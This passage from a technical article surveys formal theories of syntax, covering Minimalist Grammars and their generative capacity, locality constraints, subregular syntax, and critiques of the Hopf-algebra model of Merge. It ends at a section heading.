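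Joshi described the wider class of mildly context-sensitive formalisms by three conditions. Crossing dependencies are limited, the time needed to analyse a sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of its length, and sentence lengths show constant growth, meaning that the gaps between possible lengths don't keep widening. Minimalist Grammars also belong to the class. The hypothesis that all human languages fit in it is widely accepted but could still be wrong. The known candidate for a counterexample is Old Georgian, where a noun inside another noun phrase could take that phrase's case ending as well as its own. If this could continue without limit, the endings would multiply faster than constant growth allows, but Kallmeyer finds it unclear whether it could.

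Other exact formalisms lie outside the class, such as type-logical grammars, which treat the derivation of a sentence as a proof in logic. *Type-logical grammars and formal languages* (2026) reports that most of those it examines violate the class's conditions on growth and analysis time, though they still seem weaker than context-sensitive grammars.

### Three theories built on constraints

Lexical-Functional Grammar gives each sentence a context-free tree and a functional structure that records grammatical relations such as subject and object. It forbids trees that repeat a category without adding any words, which keeps the number of analyses finite. But Berwick complains that its grammars can require whole functional structures to match, which permits some very unnatural grammars. For example, if every phrase divides into two parts whose functional structures must match, the two parts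 have the same depth at every level, so sentences can only have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … words.

Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar describes words and phrases as bundles of features, and a grammar is a set of exact constraints on those bundles. One constraint requires a phrase to share the category of its main word, which rules out a prepositional phrase built around a verb. The notation can encode any computer program, so only the constraints a linguist writes limit what a grammar allows. Stefan Müller's CoreGram project develops grammars of several very different languages with a shared core, which makes the proposed common constraints explicit.

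Optimality Theory, which linguists use mainly for sound patterns, has constraints that a language may break. All languages share the constraints but rank them differently. Suppose there are three: syllables begin with a consonant, speakers add no sounds, and speakers drop no sounds. Given the syllable "a", a language breaks whichever constraint it ranks last, so it may keep "a", add a consonant to it or drop it. No ranking makes speakers turn "pa" into "a", because that breaks two constraints and keeping "pa" breaks none. A list of constraints therefore determines exactly which patterns are impossible, and adding one constraint can change which ones are.

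| Theory | String languages it can generate | What an experimenter must still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Transformational grammar, 1960s | Every recursively enumerable language | A limit on deletion |
| Government and Binding | Context-free in Rogers's account of English | The version, and how it links phrases without free numbering |
| Tree-adjoining grammar | Mildly context-sensitive | Which small trees a human grammar may contain |
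| Combinatory categorial grammar | The same as tree-adjoining grammar, if grammars may restrict the rules | The categories and any restrictions |
| Lexical-Functional Grammar | At most context-sensitive | Limits on comparing functional structures |
| Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar | Every recursively enumerable language | Which constraints hold in all languages |
| Optimality Theory | Depends on the constraints | The list of constraints |

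### Same strings, different structures

An exact theory can be too permissive to test. The class of mildly context-sensitive languages, for example, includes languages that place a marker exactly four words after the verb, since counting to four takes only a fixed amount of memory. Generative linguists consider such a rule impossible in human languages, but a network that learned it would not contradict the hypothesis that human languages are mildly context-sensitive.

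Strings also cannot settle some disputes between exact theories. Combinatory categorial grammar can treat "Alice scolds" as a unit, which directly accounts for "Alice scolds and Carol praises Bill". In a standard tree-adjoining analysis, "scolds Bill" is the unit, and the grammar needs something extra for that sentence. But the two formalisms generate the same string languages, so each can describe any set of acceptable strings that the other can. Comparing the probabilities a network gives to sentences has the same problem. Choosing between the theories requires evidence about structure, for instance from what sentences mean, or a limit on the grammars each theory allows.

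Shieber closed his paper by suggesting, more radically, that the best formalism for human grammars may be much more powerful than context-free grammar, and that the limits on human languages may come from the mechanisms people use to learn, understand and produce them. In that case, even a complete and exact grammar formalism would not rule out the impossible languages, and linguists would also need an equally exact model of the learner.

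## What do Minimalist Grammars make precise?

*Derivational minimalism* (Stabler, 1997) introduced Minimalist Grammars, an exact version of Minimalism in which features on the words drive every step of a derivation. A reader can work out by hand whether such a grammar generates a given sentence, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about what this class of grammars can generate.

### A lexicon and two operations

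A Minimalist Grammar is a finite lexicon, because all Minimalist Grammars use the same operations. Each entry pairs a word, which may be silent, with an ordered list of features. Stabler's *Computational perspectives on minimalism* (2010) distinguishes four kinds of features.

| Kind of feature | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Category | d, v, c | Marks a noun phrase (d), a verb phrase (v) or a clause (c) |
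| Selector | =d | Makes a word combine with a phrase of category d |
| Licensee | -wh | Makes a question phrase move |
| Licensor | +wh | Attracts a phrase that has -wh |

Merge joins two structures when the first remaining feature on the head of one is =x and the first remaining feature on the head of the other is x. It erases both features, and the head that had =x becomes the head of the result. If the structure that had =x is a single word, the other structure goes on its right, as an English object follows its verb. Otherwise, the other structure goes on its left.

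Move applies to a single structure. When the first remaining feature on the structure's head is +x, and a phrase inside it has -x as its first remaining feature, move puts that phrase at the left edge and erases both features. The shortest move constraint allows this only if exactly one head in the structure has -x as its first remaining feature, so if two phrases both have -x first, neither can move.

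A derivation is complete when the only remaining feature is the category c on the head of the whole structure. The language of the grammar is the set of strings that complete derivations produce. No derivation can build a structure like {Alice, Bill}, because both names have the category d and neither selects anything.

### "Who Alice scolds", step by step

Four entries are enough to derive the embedded question in "Carol knows who Alice scolds":

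- scolds: =d =d v
- Alice: d
- who: d -wh
- a silent complementiser (the element that opens a clause, like "that"): =v +wh c

If a phrase still has to move, the table keeps it separate from the rest of the string, as *Minimalist Grammars in the Light of Logic* (Salvati, 2011) does.

| Step | Operation | String so far | Features left on the head | Waiting to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Merge "scolds" with "who" | scolds | =d v | who (-wh) |
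| 2 | Merge the result with "Alice" | Alice scolds | v | who (-wh) |
| 3 | Merge the silent complementiser with the result | Alice scolds | +wh c | who (-wh) |
| 4 | Move "who" | who Alice scolds | c | nothing |

The four entries start with nine features between them. Each step erases two, so after four steps only c is left.

This lexicon generates exactly two strings, "who Alice scolds" and "who scolds Alice". The second results if "Alice" merges first and "who" second. The lexicon does not generate "Alice scolds Alice", because +wh would have nothing to attract. The language becomes infinite if we add "knows", with the features =c =d v, and a second silent complementiser, with the features =v c. "Alice knows who Alice scolds" is then a sentence, and it can be the object of another "knows".

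### What the grammars can generate

After step 2 the derivation has produced two separate strings, "Alice scolds" and "who". Only the features left on each affect what can happen next. One can therefore treat "v, with a -wh phrase waiting" as a category in its own right and write steps 2 and 4 as rules:

$$[v;\ \text{-wh}](s\,t,\ u) \leftarrow [d](s),\ [{=}d\ v;\ \text{-wh}](t,\ u)$$

$$[c](u\,t) \leftarrow [\text{+wh}\ c;\ \text{-wh}](t,\ u)$$

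The first rule combines a noun phrase s with a pair of strings (t, u) to give the pair (s t, u). The second puts the moving string u in front of t. Grammars whose categories can stand for several strings at once are called multiple context-free grammars.

This translation works only if the number of categories is finite. The lexicon contains finitely many feature lists, and the operations erase features from the front, so what remains on a head is always the tail end of some list in the lexicon. The shortest move constraint limits how many phrases can be waiting to move. If two phrases are waiting for the same feature, neither will ever move, so a successful derivation has at most one phrase waiting for each feature.

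Michaelis (1998), in *Derivational Minimalism Is Mildly Context-Sensitive*, proved that for every Minimalist Grammar, some multiple context-free grammar generates the same strings. In 2001 Michaelis and Henk Harkema independently proved the converse. Minimalist Grammars are therefore mildly context-sensitive, but somewhat more powerful than tree-adjoining grammars. For example, they can generate the language consisting of every string written three times in a row, which tree-adjoining grammars cannot.

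Standard parsing methods also work for Minimalist Grammars. For any such grammar, an efficient parser can accept all and only its sentences. Many people, however, have trouble with the grammatical sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Stabler considers it an open question whether limits outside the grammar explain such difficulties.

Minimalist Grammars and multiple context-free grammars can generate the same sets of strings, but *Old and New Minimalism* (Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky, 2023) points out that the Minimalist Grammar can be exponentially smaller. Suppose a language has ten kinds of licensee. Each may or may not have a phrase waiting to move, which gives 1,024 combinations. The equivalent multiple context-free grammar may require separate rules for "scolds" in every combination, while the Minimalist Grammar has a single entry for the word.

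### English backwards

The capacity result excludes few of the languages that generative linguists call impossible. Stabler notes that for any Minimalist Grammar, another one generates the same sentences backwards. Michaelis proved further properties of the class, from which it follows that any change a device with a fixed amount of memory could make in one pass through a sentence also leads to a language in the class. Swapping each odd-numbered word with the next is such a change, since the device has to remember only one word at a time. So if some Minimalist Grammar generates English, others generate reversed English and English with its words swapped in pairs. Both operations were on Chomsky's 1965 list of things that no human language does. (The third, a marker at the midpoint, isn't covered by this argument.)

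Stabler doubts that reversal is a fault, because the formalism still makes some word orders harder to derive than others. His evidence is the order of demonstrative, numeral, adjective and noun. If each of these selects the next, merge alone gives "these five young boys". He added licensors and licensees to the four words, allowed no other words, and tried every combination. He could derive 16 of the 24 orders, including all 14 that the syntactician Guglielmo Cinque reports as attested. Orders that take more movements also tend to be rarer, with a correlation of 0.62. Stabler warns against reading much into the correlation, since he coded both scales roughly.

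One of the two derivable but unattested orders is "young these boys five", which Steedman's combinatory categorial grammar forbids, but Steedman's rules allow several orders that Stabler could not derive. The two theories make different predictions about a small, exact set of facts, which is rare in this field. But Stabler's prediction comes from the ban on extra words as much as from merge and move, because movement can produce any order if a grammar may use additional silent heads.

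### When a constraint adds power

Syntacticians often add or drop a condition on movement to handle one construction. Minimalist Grammars show how this can affect the rest of the theory.

The shortest move constraint is one of these conditions. It correctly blocks "What do you wonder how to solve?", where "what" and "how" compete for the same position. But some languages put several question words at the front of the same clause, and the constraint forbids this unless the words have different features. By 2025 Stabler was calling it "clearly not right", though still useful to study.

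Gärtner and Michaelis, in *Some Remarks on Locality Conditions and Minimalist Grammars*, combined it with the specifier island condition, which forbids moving anything out of a phrase on the left of its head, such as a subject. This explains why English speakers reject "Who did a picture of impress Alice?" The table includes later results.

| | No specifier island condition | Specifier island condition |
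|---|---|---|
| **Shortest move constraint** | The multiple context-free languages | A smaller class |
| **No shortest move constraint** | A program can always decide whether a string is a sentence | Every recursively enumerable language |

Kobele and Michaelis proved the bottom right-hand result in 2005. Without the shortest move constraint, any number of phrases can wait for the same feature, each nested inside the next. The specifier island condition prevents a phrase from moving while another waiting phrase is still inside it, so the innermost one has to leave first. New phrases join on the outside, so the first phrase to join is the first to leave, as in a queue, and a machine with an unlimited queue can carry out any computation. Gärtner and Michaelis give a grammar that removes each phrase from the queue and puts two back, so that the queue doubles in every round. At the end it pronounces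 one word per phrase, so its sentences have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 … words.

A constraint can make a class of grammars more powerful, even though it can only remove sentences for any one lexicon. The remaining sentences may form a more complicated pattern than the full set did, so the class as a whole can cover more languages. Gärtner and Michaelis write that "constraints do not always constrain" and compare this to Peters and Ritchie's result on the transformational grammars of the 1960s. A theory with the specifier island condition alone rules out as few languages as those grammars did.

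The case with neither condition remained open for longer. Salvati proved that deciding whether such a grammar generates a given sentence is equivalent to deciding whether a formula has a proof in multiplicative exponential linear logic. In this logic a proof can normally use each assumption only once, and the assumptions correspond to phrases waiting to move. Nobody knew whether a program could always settle either question. In *Solving the Reachability Problem for Branching Vector Addition Systems*, Bizière, Leroux and Sutre (2026) proved that a program can always settle the question about the logic, after more than thirty years of attempts by others. Together with Salvati's theorem, this means that grammars with neither condition cannot generate every recursively enumerable language. The procedure may be useless in practice, because even the simplest case of the problem they solved can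 take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials.

Islands made of modifiers raise the same difficulty. In "Which book that Alice read did she like?", "she" can refer to Alice, but in "She liked the book that Alice read" it cannot. Some syntacticians explain this by adding "that Alice read" only after "which book" has moved. Adding modifiers late lets phrases get around the shortest move constraint. Gärtner and Michaelis could show that the grammars stay mildly context-sensitive only for the case where nothing may move out of a modifier. *Disentangling Notions of Specifier Impenetrability* (Kobele and Michaelis, 2011) later split the specifier island condition into three parts, which interact with late modifiers in different ways.

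Replacing one locality condition with another may therefore turn a theory that rules out a great deal into one that rules out nothing, and nobody would notice without exact versions of both theories.

### When a constraint changes nothing

Stabler tried four other changes to Minimalist Grammars, and each version generates exactly the same string languages as the original. The first adds phases by requiring that, once a phase is complete, nothing in its closed part has features left. In the second, one adverb blocks the movement of another. In the third, the same feature can trigger both selection and movement. In the fourth, selectors choose the side on which a phrase attaches.

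The reason is that the categories can do the work of a constraint. For example, "Alice has not ever scolded Bill" is acceptable and "Alice has ever scolded Bill" is not, so one might state a constraint that "ever" needs a negative word above it. The lexicon can do the same job with an additional category, v-ever:

1. "Ever" combines with a v and gives a v-ever.
2. "Not" combines with a v-ever and gives an ordinary v.
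3. "Has" selects only an ordinary v.

The unacceptable sentence now fails at step 3, without any separate constraint.

Salvati's paper generalizes this trick for strings. He shows how to combine a Minimalist Grammar with any regular language to build a new Minimalist Grammar that generates exactly the strings they share, by adding information about the states of a finite-state machine to each category. In 2011 Graf and Kobele independently extended the idea to derivations, showing that any constraint on derivations that can be stated in the logic Rogers used for Government and Binding can also be expressed through the grammar's features.

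Two syntacticians may thus disagree about whether a condition belongs to the theory of movement or to the categories of words, while their grammars generate the same sentences by the same steps. Stabler suggests that such grammars might even specify the same computation in the speaker. Strings could then not distinguish them, just as strings cannot distinguish categorial from tree-adjoining grammars. The grammars do differ in size, since a condition stated once in one may be spread over hundreds of lexical entries in the other.

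Copying goes beyond this limit. If a moved phrase can leave behind a pronounced copy of itself, the grammar has to match two phrases of unlimited length, and no finite set of categories can record them. Minimalist Grammars with such copying generate more languages than the original ones, but programs can still recognise their sentences efficiently.

The trick can also produce grammars for very unnatural languages. The strings with an even number of words form a regular language, so if English has a Minimalist Grammar, there is another for exactly those English sentences that have an even number of words. Its categories would include "verb phrase with an odd number of words", which the definition of a Minimalist Grammar allows.

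### How far the formalism is from Chomsky's theory

The proofs above concern Stabler's formalism, which Marcolli and colleagues, including Chomsky, don't accept as the Minimalist theory. They call it unsatisfactory and out of date because its trees have a left-to-right order from the start, it depends on labels and features, and it treats merge and move as two different operations. They also object to the emphasis on strings. Their own mathematical treatment of Merge uses a kind of algebra developed for trees.

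Some of these differences matter less than others. Stabler notes that merge can leave out word order if a separate function maps unordered trees to strings, and a branch of computer science already studies such functions. The absence of phases in the original version doesn't affect its string languages either. A more important difference is that Chomsky's theory has no substitute for the shortest move constraint. Phases close off the inside of a clause, but nothing limits how many phrases can gather at the edge. Stabler, like Gärtner and Michaelis, notes that phases alone therefore do not bound how much material must stay accessible.

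*A Formalization of Minimalist Syntax* (Collins and Stabler, 2016) stays closer to the mainstream theory. Its version of Merge forms unordered sets and does not match features. Each word in a derivation has a number, so "Alice scolds Alice" contains Alice₁ and Alice₂. If Alice₂ moves, both copies keep the same number, which distinguishes them from two separate uses of the word. Collins and Stabler compare this approach with one that uses chains, which are lists of the positions a phrase has occupied. They also define Transfer, the step that sends the closed part of a phase to be pronounced and interpreted. Their first version alters a structure that Merge has already built, which Minimalists want to forbid, so Collins and Stabler sketch another that does not.

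Minimalist Grammars make definite predictions, but they use devices that Chomsky has given up. The version closer to his theory makes far fewer predictions. Its definitions leave out Agree, the operation by which a verb takes on the person and number of its subject, as well as head movement, the locality conditions, feature inheritance and the special form of Merge that many Minimalists use for modifiers. Agreement and islands (phrases that block movement out of them) account for a large share of the facts about which sentences are acceptable, so these definitions alone do not determine which strings a language allows.

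Stabler (2025), in *Realizational Morphology in a Modular Minimalist Grammar*, tries to close this gap with a grammar of six steps. The first builds every possible binary-branching tree from the syntactic atoms. The second keeps the trees in which the selection features match, and the third matches the agreement features. The fourth moves heads, the fifth puts the tree into its pronounced order, and the sixth replaces abstract roots with words. The grammar follows the model of free generation followed by filters, and it fully defines each filter. Stabler conjectures that the grammars still generate the same string languages as before if they keep the shortest move constraint and delete all but one copy of a moved phrase. He has published a program that implements them.

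He split up the work because the number of rules kept growing. The simplest Minimalist Grammars need five rules (three cases of merge and two of move). Adding head movement and verb endings raised the number to 13. One later system has 31 and still doesn't cover agreement, coordination or case. In the new version, each step is simple because it handles one thing. Head movement happens after selection but before the tree gets its pronounced order, and it follows the chain of heads that select one another. This version therefore rules out moving "will" by counting words, which Ginsburg's choice did not.

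### Corpora and programs

Graf observes in *Minimalism and Computational Linguistics* that computational work on Minimalism has mostly been theoretical, although applied work has begun. The main resource is MGbank, which John Torr introduced in 2017. It reanalyses part of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with phrase structures marked by hand, as Minimalist Grammar derivations. In 2019 Torr and colleagues trained a neural network on MGbank to predict the feature list of each word in a sentence, and used those predictions to build the first wide-coverage parser for Minimalist Grammars.

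Another program, described in *Parsing as Deduction Revisited* (Indurkhya, 2022), takes a lexicon, a sentence and part of its meaning, and uses an automatic theorem prover to find a derivation. *Expectation-based Minimalist Grammars* (2021) reverses the usual direction and builds structure from the top down, with each word setting up expectations about what will follow, so that speaking and understanding can share one core derivation.

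Programs based on Chomsky's recent papers work differently. Alers-Valentín and Fong, in *Towards a Biologically-Plausible Computational Model of Human Language Cognition*, implemented Merge, Agree and phases, along with separate operations for modifiers and coordination. The program starts from a list of words and silent heads. For "The man from the city saw Mary", the list begins with "Mary" and "see" because the derivation builds the tree from the bottom up. A second bracketed list contains the parts of the subject. "The chicken is ready to eat" has two starting lists, one for each meaning.

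Alers-Valentín and Fong wrote these lists by hand, and they admit that this is circular, because one has to know which list will lead to a successful derivation before doing the derivation. A parser for Minimalist Grammars avoids the problem by looking up the words of the sentence and searching through the possible combinations. All of Alers-Valentín and Fong's examples are sentences that their program derives successfully. This is good evidence that the theory can work as a program, but much weaker evidence about which sentences it rules out.

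### Islands as a matter of memory

Subregular syntax, the approach Graf works in, starts from Minimalist Grammars and looks for much tighter limits on them, measured in memory.

Graf explains the idea with an invented language in which a word containing "a" or "o" cannot also contain "i", so that "baboba" is a word and "babobi" is not. A device that remembers the last two sounds can check this. If it ignores consonants, it only has to remember the last vowel. Linguists call the sequence of vowels a tier.

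The same device works for movement in syntax:

- This pizza, John can believe that Mary might eat.
- This pizza, John can believe the rumor that Mary might eat.

English speakers accept the first sentence but not the second, because the clause after "the rumor" is an island. In Graf's derivations, "this pizza" has a licensee called top, and the silent complementiser of the main clause has the matching licensor. The tier for this type of movement contains only the words relevant to it. In the first sentence, these are the complementiser and "this", the head of "this pizza". "This" is directly below the complementiser on the tier, however many words separate them in the full structure. The licensor must have exactly one matching licensee directly below it on the tier.

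Nouns like "rumor" also appear on the tier, so in the second sentence "rumor" comes between the complementiser and "this". The licensor then has no licensee directly below it on the tier, and the grammar therefore rejects the sentence. Enforcing the island takes no more memory than movement already required. If "rumor" appears on the tier only with some probability, the same grammar predicts the intermediate judgements that speakers often give in experiments.

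Tiers also matter for externalisation, which includes working out which copy of a moved phrase to pronounce. This is harder than building a structure that contains all the copies, which takes no extra memory. Graf shows that tiers are sufficient for this task only if syntax obeys something like the ban on improper movement, which stops a phrase that has moved to a question position from then moving to subject position. Linguists had already proposed the ban from studying sentences, and a limit on memory predicts it too.

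The subregular limits would also rule out the grammar for English sentences with an even number of words, if a conjecture Graf made in 2020 is right. He proposed that the category of any word can be worked out from its immediate surroundings in the derivation. Whether a verb phrase has an odd number of words depends on everything inside it, however deep, so under the conjecture a human lexicon could not contain a category for such phrases. This would be a definite claim about an impossible language. It is also relevant to neural networks, since researchers reported in 2023 that at least one older type is biased towards subregular patterns. Kenneth Hanson and Logan Swanson have been checking the conjecture on MGbank. Graf says it seems to hold there, but warns that the corpus may lack exactly the constructions that would refute it.

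## Is Chomsky's current theory of Merge formally sound and testable?

Chomsky has also helped formalise his own theory, working with the mathematician Matilde Marcolli and the computer scientist Robert Berwick. *Mathematical Structure of Syntactic Merge* (Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick, 2023) defines Merge using a kind of algebra that physicists apply to particle interactions, and MIT Press published their book of the same name in 2025. The definition of Merge is exact, but the algebra around it has needed repairs. The theory also leaves so much to later steps that it is hard to tell which strings of words it excludes.

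### Trees, workspaces and a list of parts

In this model, a syntactic object is either a single word or an unordered pair of syntactic objects, so it is a tree that always branches in two. The grouping matters. For example, {Alice, {scold, who}} and {{Alice, scold}, who} are different trees. A workspace is the collection of trees present at a given step of a derivation. It can contain the same tree twice, as it must for "Alice scolds Alice".

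The main new device is the coproduct, an operation that lists every way of taking parts out of a workspace. Each entry in the list records what came out and what stayed behind. Take the tree {α, {β, γ}}, where α is "Alice", β is "who" and γ is "scold". Its list has eleven entries, including these seven:

| Taken out | Left behind |
|---|---|
| nothing | {α, {β, γ}} |
| α | {β, γ} |
| β | {α, γ} |
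| γ | {α, β} |
| {β, γ} in one piece | α |
| β and γ in two pieces | α |
| the whole tree | nothing |

The other four remove α together with something else. Removing β leaves only one branch at the point that joined it to γ, so the definition removes that point too and {α, γ} remains.

Merge then has four steps. It lists the entries, selects the one that takes out the two objects to be combined, joins them under a new top node, and puts the result back with whatever is left.

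For External Merge, suppose the workspace contains the tree {α, {β, γ}} and a separate word δ, "does". One entry takes out both the tree and the word whole and leaves nothing. Merge then joins them to form {δ, {α, {β, γ}}}, or {does, {Alice, {who, scold}}}.

Internal Merge, which produces movement, takes two steps. The first removes β from {α, {β, γ}}, leaving β and {α, γ} as separate trees in the workspace. The second joins these trees, as External Merge would, to give {β, {α, γ}}. For example, {Alice, {who, scold}} becomes {who, {Alice, scold}}. In the usual Minimalist account, a silent copy of "who" remains next to "scold", but here that copy is gone.

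### Why only two kinds of Merge, and why in pairs

The same definition allows combinations that Chomsky does not want, such as Sideward Merge, in which part of one tree joins a separate tree. For example, β could move out of {α, {β, γ}} and join δ, and the workspace would then contain {β, δ} and {α, γ}.

Marcolli and colleagues exclude Sideward Merge by scoring the things that Merge joins. A part taken out of a tree scores the number of steps it was below the top, and the remainder scores the negative of that number. Merge adds the scores of the two things it joins, and only combinations with a total of zero survive. External Merge joins whole trees, so its total is zero. In the Internal Merge above, β scores 2 and the remainder scores −2, so the total is again zero. Sideward Merge joins β, which scores 2, to δ, which scores 0, so the total is 2 and the model discards the combination.

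This works, but Internal Merge carries no penalty because of the minus sign. The three say they wanted to restate Minimal Search, the principle linguists already used to exclude the unwanted cases, in algebraic terms. Their algebra therefore translates the principle without giving a new reason to believe it.

They also offer a counting argument, based on their calculation that Sideward Merge adds a part to the workspace, but it fails in this example. The workspace has six points before Sideward Merge, in {α, {β, γ}} and δ, and six after it, in {β, δ} and {α, γ}. Internal Merge also leaves the total at six, so the count doesn't distinguish the two operations.

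Marcolli and colleagues' argument that Merge must be binary is easier to check. An operation that always joined three objects could build trees of three, five or seven words but never of two or four, so "Alice sleeps" would have no structure. They show that joining any fixed number larger than two leaves similar gaps and also generates things that binary Merge does not. The argument does not exclude a grammar that sometimes joins two objects and sometimes three, and their own book includes a further operation, FormSet, that can put more than two objects under one node.

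Marcolli and colleagues prefer this model to Stabler's partly because of its algebra. They found that Stabler's move has a different and more awkward structure than his merge, whereas in this model both come from one definition. But they set aside questions about strings, so their model has no result like Michaelis's proof.

### Does Merge form a Hopf algebra?

Marcolli recognised the algebra from earlier work. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Algebra of Language*, Alain Connes and Dirk Kreimer showed, in work that began in 1999, that structures called Hopf algebras underlie renormalisation, the procedure physicists use to get finite answers from calculations that produce infinities. Marcolli worked on this with Connes from 2004 to 2008. In their book, Marcolli, Chomsky and Berwick call it "a striking result of significant importance" that language has the same structure.

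In *Does Merge Form a Hopf Algebra?*, Bekki (2026) checked whether Merge has this algebraic structure. A Hopf algebra needs a product, which here puts workspaces side by side, and a coproduct, which here lists the ways to divide a tree into a removed part and a remainder. The coproduct must be coassociative, which means that dividing the removed part again must give the same three-way divisions, each equally often, as dividing the remainder again.

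With the coproduct described above, it does not. Bekki's counterexample is the division of {α, {β, γ}} into β, γ and α:

1. If one divides the removed part again, there are two ways to reach it. The removed part can be {β, γ} in one piece or β and γ in two pieces. Both leave α, and both can then be divided into β and γ.
2. If one divides the remainder again, there is one way. Taking out β leaves {α, γ}, and taking out γ then leaves α.

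The 2023 paper gave a proof that this coproduct is coassociative. Bekki reports that the 2025 book withdraws the proof, acknowledges that the two lists match only if one ignores how often each entry occurs, and says that a separate paper will correct the numbers. That paper had not appeared by November 2026.

The error leaves Merge well defined, because Merge uses the coproduct only once and so does not need coassociativity. Bekki shows that the book's procedure for assigning meanings to trees, which it borrows from renormalisation, also still works step by step. However, the book can no longer appeal to general theorems about Hopf algebras, so it loses part of its analogy with physics. Bekki adds that Hopf algebras of trees also appear in numerical integration and in parsing, so finding one in both linguistics and quantum field theory would not prove that language and physics obey the same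 principle.

Each of the four other coproducts Bekki examined is coassociative or can be made so. The original one by Connes and Kreimer is coassociative, but the trees it leaves behind do not always branch in two. Xiao's 2026 coproduct avoids the double counting by never taking out both branches of the same point as separate pieces. For {α, {β, γ}}, this leaves eight of the eleven entries, one for each subset of the three words.

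The book uses another coproduct for meaning, called contraction, which replaces the removed part with a single leaf whose label records what was there. Taking β out of {α, {β, γ}} leaves {α, {⟨β⟩, γ}}. Bekki found that the book gives no rule for labelling when the removed part already contains such a leaf. If one next takes out {⟨β⟩, γ} and the new label records that piece as it stands, the label differs from the one produced by taking out {β, γ} whole, and the lists no longer match. Bekki repairs this by restoring β before writing the label. He proved that contraction is coassociative exactly when the label does not depend on what has already been removed from the piece.

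A Hopf algebra of this type also needs a measure of size under which the sizes of the parts add up to the size of the whole and only the empty workspace has size zero. Neither of the book's two measures meets both conditions for contraction. Bekki supplied one that does by counting the tree's lines and ordinary leaves and excluding workspaces in which a marked leaf stands alone.

Marcolli and Skigin's *Merge on workspaces as Hopf algebra Markov chain* (2025) studies repeated Merge as a random process in which each step depends only on the current workspace. According to Bekki, they shortened the label to the main word of the removed phrase. Their coproduct is also coassociative if one adds some assumptions missing from their definition.

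### What a moved phrase leaves behind

The more serious objection is that the algebraic model lacks the copy that movement should leave behind. Chomsky's No Tampering Condition forbids Merge from changing the objects it combines, so moving "who" should leave {Alice, {who, scold}} intact inside the larger tree. In a March 2026 note on his blog, Ordinary Working Grammarian, Chris Collins, Stabler's co-author on the formalisation described in the previous section, pointed out that the algebraic model breaks this condition. The note's abstract adds that the model misses reconstruction effects, which he calls the main empirical reason for believing in copies.

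Reconstruction means interpreting a moved phrase as if it were still in its old position. In "Which picture of herself did Alice like?", "herself" refers to Alice. A word like "herself" must normally be below the phrase it refers to in the tree, but "herself" is not below "Alice" where speakers pronounce it. A silent copy of "which picture of herself" after "like" would be below "Alice", which explains why "herself" can refer to her. This explanation fails if Merge deletes the copy.

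Marcolli and her co-authors do not seem to have answered Collins in print, though they had discussed the lost copy earlier. Marcolli and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nothing is really cancelled, because the removed phrase remains on the other side of the entry. *Syntax-Semantics Interface* (Marcolli, Berwick and Chomsky, 2023) used contraction for interpretation because it leaves a leaf that can serve as a trace of the moved phrase.

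Bekki thinks this is not enough and states two conditions, Retention and Identifiability, that whatever movement leaves behind must meet to be interpreted.

Retention means that one can recover the structure from the old position. His example is "Someone introduced him to every friend of John's", where "him" cannot refer to John. The phrase "every friend of John's" can silently move to the top of the sentence, giving the meaning "for every friend, someone or other made the introduction". "Him" is then no longer above "John", and nothing in the new position prevents "him" from referring to John. To explain why speakers reject that reading, the theory must include the fact that "John" was inside the phrase when the phrase was below "him".

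Identifiability means that one can tell which higher phrase, if any, corresponds to the old position. In "A girl who hates every boy kissed every boy", the second "every boy" can move to the top, which gives "for every boy, there is a girl who hates every boy and kissed him". The structure now contains "every boy" three times: at the top, in the old position and after "hates". If one matches the top one with the one after "hates", the sentence instead means that for every boy there is a girl who hates him and kissed every boy. One can't tell from the words alone which match is right.

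None of the five coproducts satisfies both conditions.

| Coproduct | What remains of {α, {β, γ}} without β | Coassociative? | Retention | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connes and Kreimer's | α, and γ under a bare point | Yes | No | No |
| Deletion, the book's choice for Merge | {α, γ} | No | No | No |
| Contraction, the book's choice for meaning | {α, {⟨β⟩, γ}}, with the whole phrase in the label | With Bekki's rule | Only in the label | No |
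| Marcolli and Skigin's | The same shape, with only the main word in the label | With added assumptions | No | No |
| Xiao's | {α, γ} | Yes | No | No |

Part of this problem is older than the work of Marcolli and her co-authors. Bekki notes that ordinary Minimalism keeps the full copy, so it satisfies Retention, but it has lacked Identifiability since 1995, when Chomsky adopted the Inclusiveness Condition. This condition forbids syntax to add anything that was not in the words, including the index numbers linguists had used to link a phrase to its trace. For thirty years syntacticians could write that a chain of copies is interpreted in the right way and leave the details to semantics. Writing down a coproduct requires saying exactly what is in the old position, which makes the gap obvious.

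Bekki sees at least three ways forward. One is to drop the two conditions and use a theory of meaning without variables, such as one that represents meanings as vectors. Another is to add indices, which he says produces a Hopf algebra that meets both conditions but violates Inclusiveness. He cites a related proposal by Avery Andrews, who leaves the copy in place, marks it as cancelled and numbers the words as Collins and Stabler do. The third is to keep both copies and give up the Hopf algebra, along with the analogy with physics. Andrews (2025), in *Glue Semantics for Hopf algebraic Minimalism*, had already tried to use a method from Lexical-Functional Grammar to give meanings to the model's trees.

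### The distance between Merge and the sentences people say

Repairing the algebra would not make the theory easier to test on strings. Core Merge is the same for every language, and the filters, including those that set word order, apply after it. In *Encoding syntactic objects and Merge operations in function spaces*, Marcolli and Berwick find it "difficult to envision appropriate empirical tests" that would examine core Merge directly, because observed language is the product of all this filtering.

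The core on its own excludes no string. From any sequence of words, such as "of the Alice scolds the", Merge can combine the last two words, then add the word before them, and so on back to the first. Externalisation could then pronounce the words starting with the last one added, which gives the original sequence. A claim that this string is not English, or could not belong to any human language, has to come from the filters or from limits on externalisation.

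The same goes for the ban on rules that count words. Merge can build a tree for every sentence that "move the third word" would produce. The core excludes a way of computing the sentences, but a language model learns from the sentences alone. Marcolli and colleagues describe externalisation as a correspondence between trees and strings, not a function. One part of it adds a word order, and another applies the constraints of the particular language. This description does not yet limit what externalisation could do.

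Marcolli and her collaborators have since written mathematical versions of the filters for phases and for roles like scolder and scolded, so part of the filtering is becoming as exact as Merge. In *Encoding syntactic objects*, she and Berwick also suggest testing the theory indirectly, by assuming its core and deriving consequences closer to something experiments can measure.

### A cost that predicts how rare a construction is

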